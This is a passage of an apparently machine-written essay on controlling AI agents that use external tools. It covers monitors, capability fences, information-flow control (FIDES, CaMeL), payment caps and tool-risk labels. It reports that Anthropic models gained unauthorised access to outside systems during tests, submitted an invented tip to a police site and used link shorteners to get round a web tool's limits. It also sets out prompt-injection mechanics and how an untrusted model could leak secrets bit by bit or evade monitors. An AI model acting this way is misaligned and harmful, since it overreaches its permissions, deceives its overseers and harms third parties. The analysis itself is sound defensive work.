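Several of their reasons apply to agents with little change. Ordinary network traffic is so varied that most unfamiliar traffic is harmless, and most new tools are harmless too. The public data sets for testing were old and partly simulated, and traffic in a small laboratory differs from traffic on a large network. Errors are also more harmful than in a task like recommending books, because each false alarm takes up an analyst's time and each missed attack may do serious damage.

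Sommer and Paxson thought machine learning could still be useful for this purpose. They advised researchers to aim a detector at a narrow, well-defined threat, and to find out why it works instead of relying on its detection and false alarm rates. For the accounts agent, that would mean looking for "payments to accounts outside the company's records" rather than "unusual tool calls".

The comparison with agents is limited in two ways. An agent's operator has more control, because the host can hold every call to an unlisted tool, while a network that refused all unfamiliar traffic would soon be unusable. But deliberate evasion may be a bigger concern with agents. Sommer and Paxson ranked it below their other concerns because they thought most attackers of the time looked for easy targets and wouldn't study one site's detector, whereas an untrusted model works under the same protocol every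 day and may have good reason to study it.

### When the test itself is open-ended

A test can have an open-ended action space even when its designers think they have closed it. In July 2026 the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the model had been told it had no internet access. The models therefore had more possible actions than the testers had written down, so the first premise of the transfer argument was false.

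Anthropic found these incidents in a review of more than 141,000 evaluation runs. If each incident was a single run, the rate was about two in 100,000, and a test of 300 runs drawn from the same pool would have had a 99.4% chance of containing none. Most of the runs presumably had no connection to exploit, so the rate among those that did could have been far higher.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), which came out of a wider review, describes four kinds of action on real websites and servers: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around a web-fetching tool's limits. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact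 and were much less severe than the earlier incidents.

In some of these tests, Anthropic deliberately gave the model internet access to grade it on realistic tasks. Even a single web tool has unlimited uses, and no tester could list every form the model might submit with it. In one case, the model submitted an invented tip through a police department's website. Many ordinary web tasks involve submitting forms, so a monitor that classified the action only as "submits a form" would have had no basis for blocking it.

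The account is good evidence that such actions happen, but it doesn't show how often. As Rijo points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026), it gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts that Anthropic reviewed.

Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch this behaviour. This protects the owners of other websites, but it also makes the tests less like the work of an agent with web access, so the third premise becomes harder to satisfy. Anthropic reports that the new tools blocked every case it described, but those cases were already known, so the result has the same limits as a monitor's score on known tools.

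Anthropic's earlier changes, made after the July incidents, address the first premise more directly. It admits that it had relied largely on one defence, the configuration of the test environment, and had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. It now asks testers to verify before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, to state in the prompt what the model may and may not touch, and to monitor runs as they happen. In its own evaluations, a classifier blocks an escape attempt before the call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

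In a September assessment of the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic also concluded that the behaviour was unlikely to arise in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. This is a reasonable argument about tasks, since the models' actions stayed within the narrow scope of the exercises, and in some cases the models tried to stop the task. It is weaker for an untrusted model, whose harmful actions may not depend on instructions. The October cases came from a review that extended beyond cybersecurity tests, which suggests that milder forms of the behaviour can occur without instructions to carry out a cyberattack.

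### What other tests could support

The company could hold out whole families of tools. For example, it could build and tune its monitor without looking at any of the tools from five accounting suppliers, then measure the protocol with those tools connected. Holding out single tools would make the test too easy, because tools from one supplier tend to share names, wording and parameters. Abbasi and colleagues' experiment with hidden tool names shows how much this kind of test can reveal.

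The resulting claim would be that a protocol built without seeing a family fails on at most a certain share of families like these. The number of families limits how precise this claim can be, however many runs the company does with each. If the protocol performs acceptably on 20 out of 20 held-out families, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of families where it wouldn't is 14%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 families. The claim also requires the next supplier to resemble the held-out ones, which isn't guaranteed because suppliers aren't drawn at random.

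Testing with altered metadata takes less work, because the company can rewrite the descriptions of its existing tools. Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) did this in *ToolRobustBench* with seven models and 16 simulated tools. They changed tool names and descriptions, the wording of users' requests, the results tools returned, and the errors and delays that occurred while tools ran. Models that handled the unaltered tasks well did considerably worse on the altered ones, and changes to the returned results hurt performance most.

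Combining two kinds of change produced failures that the separate tests didn't explain, so testing each change separately and adding up the results would miss some failures. Zheng and colleagues used 14 specific alterations, which make 91 pairs, and running 300 trials of every pair would take 27,300 trials. Their tests also measured whether an agent could complete a single tool call, not whether a monitor would catch a harmful one.

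If the company's protocol passed such a test, the company could claim that the protocol's results don't depend on the wording of the tool descriptions, at least within the range of wordings it tried. That would be valuable, since suppliers often revise descriptions. But rewriting a description doesn't change the tool's code, so the test can't show what happens when a tool gains a new ability.

Retesting whenever the tools change supports a simpler claim, that the bound holds for the current set until the next change. The company can keep the claim true without gaps by having the host hold every new or revised tool until the protocol has passed with it. The number of trials and the length of the delay depend on how the company groups the changes. For the larger operator, with 40 text changes a month, running 300 trials for each change would take 12,000 trials a month. Testing all the changes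 together once a month would take only 300, but some tools would be out of use for weeks.

Frequent retesting also makes clean results less reliable. A protocol with a failure rate of exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of passing 300 trials without a failure. If every monthly version of the protocol had that rate, the chance that at least one of the year's twelve tests would have no failures is about 45%. Keeping this chance to 5% would take 543 trials in each test. If the company finds a failure, adjusts the monitor and runs the same trials again, a clean result mostly shows that the adjustment worked on those trials. The company needs new trials for the original statistical bound to apply.

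A supplier can change a tool's code without changing its text, and a change the company doesn't notice won't trigger a retest. Unnoticed changes are less of a problem for claims about effects, such as a claim that no run can send more than £5,000 to an account outside the company's records, whichever tool the agent uses. Such a claim limits the harm from a failure, and the limit would hold even if the company didn't know how often the model attempts one.

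A test of that claim would examine the mechanism that enforces the limit. The second premise is easier to satisfy for this mechanism, because a fixed program that checks amounts and account numbers can't choose to save its worst behaviour for deployment. The company would still have to show that every payment passes through the mechanism, including any the invoice firm makes from its own computers.

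## Limiting effects instead of listing actions

The company can't list every tool its agent might one day use. But a tool can do harm only by changing something or passing on information, and there are far fewer routes for doing either than there are tools. To take money out of the company's bank account, for example, a tool has to get the bank to make a transfer, whatever its name and description. A guard on transfers therefore covers `send_money`, `settle_invoice` and tools that nobody has written yet.

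### Many tools, few channels

Four channels account for most of the serious harm that the accounts agent could do:

| Channel | Where a guard can stand | Example of a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The operating system of the computer that runs the tool | The tool can read one folder and write to none |
| Network | A gateway between the company and the internet | The tool can reach only the invoice firm's address |
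| Credentials | The program that issues them | Each credential expires after one run |
| Money | The bank, or payment software in front of it | No transfers to unapproved accounts |

A guard on a channel limits the effects eₜ(a, w) directly, so it works without a list of the calls in Aₜ or the class k(a) the overseer has assigned to each. The limit therefore still holds when new tools are added, as long as no tool can reach the channel without passing through the guard.

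Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), called this condition complete mediation, which means that the system checks that every access to every object is authorized. The system has to identify the source of each request reliably, and its designers should be wary of reusing the result of an earlier check. A gateway that has stored an earlier approval for the invoice server to receive supplier records may keep sending them after the company has withdrawn permission.

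Under the principle of least privilege, each program and user gets only the powers that the job requires. A tool that looks up transactions, for example, needs a bank credential that lets it read them but not make payments. This limits the damage from a mistake and reduces the auditing needed, because if only one program can order transfers, the company knows which program to examine most carefully.

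Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend denying access by default, because mistakes are then easier to notice. If a list of permissions omits a useful tool, somebody will find that the tool doesn't work, whereas perhaps nobody will notice that a list of bans omits a harmful one. Under default denial, the company can still give a new tool limited access. If it can run the tool on its own computers, it can start with no network connection, no credentials and one readable folder, and add more when a task needs it.

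The weak point is the assumption that the company knows all the channels. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that it is hard to prove a system prevents every unauthorised use, because its designers have to anticipate every threat. The company might overlook a fifth channel, such as a supplier's website that accepts orders on credit, which the agent could use to put the company in debt without moving any money.

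### Granting and revoking tools during a run

The tools an agent needs can change during a run, and so can the risk of letting it use them. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) defines a capability monitor that tracks which tools an agent may currently use. The paper is about prompt injection, meaning attacks through planted instructions.

Let C be the set of tools the agent holds. The monitor has three rules:

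- It allows a call to a tool in C and denies every other call.
- When trusted input v arrives, it adds the tools that v grants, G(v), so C becomes C ∪ G(v).
- When the agent reads untrusted content, it removes a fixed set of tools R, so C becomes C \ R.

Suppose the accounts agent starts with `read_inbox` and `get_transactions`. A payment order from the accounts manager grants it `send_money`, the only tool in R.

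| Event | Monitor's response | Can the agent use `send_money` afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| The run starts | – | No |
| The manager's payment order arrives | Adds `send_money` | Yes |
| The agent calls `send_money` to pay the bill in the order | Allows the call | Yes |
| The agent calls `settle_invoice` | Denies the call | Yes |
| The agent reads an email from outside | Removes `send_money` | No |
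| The agent calls `send_money` as the email asks | Denies the call | No |

The monitor doesn't need to know what `settle_invoice` does in order to deny it. Nobody has granted that tool, so it isn't in C.

Dongol uses the term "fence" for removing tools from an agent after it reads untrusted data. To judge whether a fence works, Dongol compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys planted instructions. The agent is relatively secure if it has no leaks that the reference agent doesn't also have.

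Dongol proves, with the proof checker Isabelle, that a fence makes any plan relatively secure if the fence permanently removes every tool that planted text could call. The proof assumes that each planted instruction leads to one call, that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing.

The restriction on the agent's tools has to take effect no later than the first untrusted read. In one of Dongol's examples, the agent reads an email, then a secret, and only then gives up its sending tool, so an instruction planted in the email can make it send the secret first. Returning the tools while the email is still in the model's context is also unsafe, so a monitor should return them only in a fresh session.

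The drawback is that the accounts agent can no longer read a bill in its inbox and then pay it, which is its main job. Dongol notes that a monitor that denied every call would also be relatively secure, so the company has to check separately that the agent can finish its tasks. One solution is to have a person approve payments after the read. The approval should specify the account and the amount. If it merely allows one use of `send_money`, the agent could follow a planted instruction and pay somebody else first, and the monitor would then deny the payment the person wanted.

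### Labels that follow the information

A fence treats the whole run as contaminated after one email. Information-flow control is more precise because it labels each piece of data and updates the labels as the data moves. The idea is much older than agents. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a system called ADEPT that gave each new file the highest secrecy classification of any data used to create it.

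Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present a system for agents called FIDES. Its labels record whether data is trusted and who may read it. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted, and only people who may read all the sources may read the result. FIDES can then apply two rules:

- The agent can take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision to take it and the call's arguments come from trusted data.
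- Data can leave through a channel only if everyone who receives it may read it.

FIDES also hides untrusted tool results from the main model. For example, it stores an email in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The main model can ask a second model, which has no tools, to summarise the email, and can then pass the summary to another tool without reading it. If the main model needs to learn something from the email, FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no, so text planted in the email can influence later decisions only through that answer.

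Costa and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack, and the number of attacks that succeeded in a separate test.

| Design | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent, with rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
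| FIDES, with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The rules stopped every attack in both designs, and hiding data recovered some of the lost usefulness in every area except travel. Usefulness fell in banking partly because many tasks there require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules prevent. A more capable model, o1, raised FIDES's success on travel tasks from 41% to 68%, so part of the loss came from GPT-4o's difficulty in working with variables.

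In CaMeL, a related design, a planning model writes a whole program before the agent reads any untrusted data. The program can contain branches, and untrusted data can affect which branch runs, but it can't add new steps. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with five models in systems where one agent gives tasks to others. CaMeL cut the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. On a separate set of professional tasks, it reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5.

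The remaining attacks succeeded because one agent copied untrusted text into its instructions to another, which treated the text as a request from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data separately. The change stopped every attack in the test but lowered the score on the professional tasks by another 3.2 points. So an operator can't assume that a system is safe just because each agent in it is safe.

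The benefit of these designs on AgentDojo can now be very small. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might succeed. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), all the models tested resisted 105 AgentDojo attacks even without policy enforcement. In *SPA* (2026), information-flow control prevented the only four successful attacks but lowered the completion rate from 53.0% to 29.0%. The better reason to use these designs is that their rules still apply when a model obeys planted text.

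Some newer systems try to recover from a blocked action. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent read untrusted data in a temporary branch that can return only certain values, so the main run stays clean. The agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. The operator can also make exceptions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that an agent may have good reason to follow outside documentation. It argues that a policy should authorise each exception and that the system should still enforce limits on it as the agent runs.

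External tools are another problem for these designs. FIDES labels a model's response by combining the labels of the conversation and the tool list, and Costa and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are trusted. If the company labelled the invoice firm's descriptions as untrusted, every response from a model that read them would be untrusted, and the first rule would block all consequential actions. The company could replace the descriptions with its own, or leave the firm's tools out of runs that make payments.

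CaMeL also requires the format of a tool's results in advance, because its planner writes the program before the tool returns any. Peters-Gill and colleagues added these formats to the tool descriptions in their tests. The supplier of an external tool would have to provide the format and keep it accurate.

### When the model itself is untrusted

These designs mostly protect a trustworthy model from malicious instructions in the text it reads, but in AI control the model itself may be malicious. In the earlier table, such a model could make a harmful payment before reading its mail, while it still held `send_money` and the fence had not yet taken effect. Dongol's theorem doesn't cover this case, because the paper excludes untrusted planners, misleading tool descriptions and agents whose model chooses every call.

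Whether a guarantee carries over depends on what it assumes about the model:

| Safeguard | What it assumes | With an untrusted model |
|---|---|---|
| Denying a tool that nobody granted | The monitor sees every call | Still works |
| Requiring approval of the exact call | The approver judges it correctly | Still works |
| Removing tools after an untrusted read | The harm starts with the text | Misses earlier calls |
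| FIDES's rule about consequential actions | The model makes good decisions from trusted data | Fails |
| FIDES's rule about who may read data | The labels are correct | Works for direct transfers of data |
| CaMeL's fixed program | The planning model is honest | Needs a separate check of the program |

FIDES's rule about readers prevents only direct leaks, because a model can also reveal information through its choice of calls. In one of Dongol's examples, an agent protected by CaMeL-style labels sends 1 or 0 depending on an answer derived from private notes. Both numbers are public, so each call passes the check, but the recipient still learns something about the notes. An untrusted model could send a long secret this way, one digit at a time.

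CaMeL's program is still useful against an untrusted model, because a person or a monitor can read it before anything runs. A short program that pays three named suppliers is much easier to review than an agent that chooses each call as it goes. But if nobody reviews the program, CaMeL will carry out a harmful plan, except for any calls that its rules about data forbid.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) tested safeguards outside the model by assuming an attacker had already taken over the model. Muruaga inserted a harmful call, taken from existing attack tests, right after the agent's first legitimate call, so the result didn't depend on whether the model would have resisted. The safeguards reduced the success rate of data theft in AgentDojo from 75–100%, depending on the domain, to zero. They also blocked all 544 data-theft cases in another collection.

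Other kinds of harm were harder to stop. A check that compared each action with the declared task reduced successful destructive actions from 38.6% to 4.0%, and manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%. Ordinary task completion fell by 8.6 or 13.9 points, depending on the settings. An untrusted model could concentrate on the kinds of action that still got through, so these rates aren't an upper limit on what it could achieve.

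Kravchenko and colleagues make the stronger claim that even a model completely controlled by an adversary can't make their system release data against the rules unless someone authorized to approve an exception does so. The claim relies on the operator's record of what each tool does, and it doesn't cover faulty external tools.

### Hints and contracts

Suppliers can describe their tools' risks with four labels in the Model Context Protocol. If a supplier leaves a label out, the standard assumes the more dangerous answer:

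| Label | What it tells the host | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Whether the tool leaves its environment unchanged | No |
| `destructiveHint` | Whether its changes may be destructive rather than only additions | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Whether the host can safely repeat the same call | No |
| `openWorldHint` | Whether the tool deals with outside people or systems | Yes |

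These defaults protect the company from a supplier who forgets to label a tool, but not from one who labels it falsely. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol's blog therefore treats all four labels as hints, which inform a decision, rather than contracts, which are enforced. For a guarantee that a tool can't send data out, the post recommends network controls or a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs.

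The company can still use hints from a supplier it doesn't trust, as long as the hints only add restrictions. If the invoice firm labels a tool as destructive, the host can ask for confirmation before each call, and a false label wastes only some time. But the host shouldn't rely on the firm's read-only label to skip a confirmation.

### Why risk belongs to a combination of tools

A tool's risks depend partly on what else the agent can use, so a label on a single tool can't describe them all. In Dongol's example, an agent is secure if it has only a tool for reading email or only a tool for fetching web pages. With both, it can read a planted instruction and leak a secret by putting it in the address of a page it fetches.

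The Model Context Protocol post describes a similar danger, which the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". It arises when an agent can read private data, read untrusted content and communicate with outsiders. For the accounts agent, `get_transactions` provides the private data and `read_inbox` provides the untrusted content. The invoice server's `add_note` would let the agent communicate with outsiders, because suppliers can read the notes.

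Reviewing every combination separately would take a lot of work. The original twelve tools make 66 pairs and 220 groups of three, and adding three more raises these numbers to 105 and 455. Muruaga avoids this by prohibiting combinations of action types instead of tools. The company could similarly record which of the three properties each tool has, and have the host run this check before each call:

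```python
DANGEROUS = {"private_data", "untrusted_text", "sends_out"}

def allow(run, tool):
    combined = run.properties | tool.properties
    if DANGEROUS <= combined:      # all three are present
        return False
    run.properties = combined
    return True
```

An unfamiliar tool would start with all three properties, so the host would block it until someone had reviewed it. The check includes the properties of the tool being called because one tool can both read and send. Kravchenko and colleagues describe a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call. A monitor that checked only what the agent had already read would allow the call and record the ledger access after the email had been sent.

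An untrusted model can cause harm without planted text, so the company should treat `untrusted_text` as present from the start. Any run that reads private data then loses every tool that sends data out, including a lookup on another firm's server. The company could reduce this loss of usefulness by dividing the work among agents, since *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that giving sensitive tools to particular agents can preserve more of it. The host would still have to control what the agents send one another, or an agent that reads private data could pass it to one that can send it out.

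### Effects on someone else's computers

The company's guards don't control what happens inside the invoice server. If the server holds copies of the company's invoices, a permitted call could delete or approve them without touching any of the company's own files or accounts.

The server may also have more authority than the agent that calls it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an example from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, for the output. The customer had no right to change that file but the compiler did, so the system let the compiler overwrite it.

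The compiler was a confused deputy because it acted for a customer but used its own authority. Hardy's solution was a capability, an unforgeable ticket that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The customer would have had to hand over a ticket for the debugging file and could not have supplied one for the billing file.

Kearns (2026), in *MCP in production*, notes that a tool server that uses its own credentials for many callers is in the same position. Suppose the invoice firm's server can settle any customer's invoice, and the accounts agent sends it another customer's invoice number. If the server checks only its own permission, it will settle that invoice. Kearns recommends that a server check on every call whether the caller owns the item named in the call.

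The accounts company can't add that check to another firm's server. The company's host can refuse invoice numbers that don't appear in the company's records, which would keep its own agent from misusing the server. But if another customer's agent sends one of the company's invoice numbers, the request never passes through the company's systems, so the company has to rely on the invoice firm to reject it.

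### A payment cap and a list of approved payees

Even if no run can send more than £5,000 to an account outside the company's records, as claimed earlier, 10,000 runs a day could together send up to £50 million a day to such accounts. The company needs a limit on the total, and it can also refuse all payments to unapproved accounts.

Suppose it normally pays suppliers £1.6 million a day and sets a daily cap of £2 million. All payments from its main bank account go through this function, which the agent can't change:

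```python
def pay(account, amount):
    global spent_today
    with lock:                                # one check at a time
        if account not in approved_payees or amount <= 0:
            return hold_for_review()
        if spent_today + amount > DAILY_CAP:
            return hold_for_review()
        spent_today += amount
    bank.transfer(account, amount)
```

The lock matters because many runs happen at once. If the company had already spent £1,998,000 and 100 runs each requested a £1,500 payment at the same moment, each payment on its own would fit under the cap. Without the lock, all of them could go through, taking the total £148,000 over the cap.

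The list of approved payees has to be outside the agent's control too, so `edit_supplier` must not be able to change it. A person should approve each new account instead. If 1% of runs involve a new supplier, that person would have 100 accounts to check each day. If each check takes as long as an audit, this would take a fifth as much work as the 500 daily audits assumed earlier.

A cap also delays legitimate payments. If the daily total follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of £200,000, it will exceed a £2 million cap on about six of 250 working days a year. Raising the cap to £2.2 million reduces this to about one day every three years, but increases the possible daily loss by 10%.

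The invoice server's payments may not go through `pay`. If the company has authorised the firm to draw on its main account, `settle_invoice` can bypass both limits unless the bank enforces them. It would be safer to withdraw that authority and give the firm access to a separate account with £20,000 and no overdraft. However many tools the firm adds, it can't take more than that from the account until the company tops it up, as long as the agent can't order the top-up. If the firm instead pays suppliers with its own money and bills the company later, neither limit caps what the company owes, so the company would need a contract that does.

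With the separate account in place and no such credit from the invoice firm, the possible losses are:

| Harm | Limit | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Payments from the main account to unapproved accounts | None get through | The payee list |
| Wrong payments to approved suppliers | £2 million a day | The cap |
| Wrong payments through the invoice server | £20,000 between top-ups | The separate account's balance |
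| Penalties for bills the agent fails to pay | No limit | – |
| Private data sent to a supplier | No limit | – |
| Changes to records on the invoice server | No limit | – |

Even a permitted payment can leak data. An 18-character payment reference is long enough to hold a password, and the supplier will see it on a bank statement. The company can prevent this by having its own software write the reference from the invoice number.

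Wrong payments would also be harder to make if `pay` could send only the amount of an unpaid invoice to the supplier named on it. An approved supplier would then receive money only for invoices on record, and only once for each. But an untrusted model that enters the invoices itself could invent one, so `pay` has to use invoices that someone else has checked.

A daily cap doesn't limit the total loss if nobody notices the wrong payments. If the company compares payments with invoices only once a month, an untrusted model could misdirect up to £42 million over 21 working days. Checking every evening would reduce the possible loss to about one day's cap, if the check reliably found wrong payments and the model couldn't alter the records used for it.
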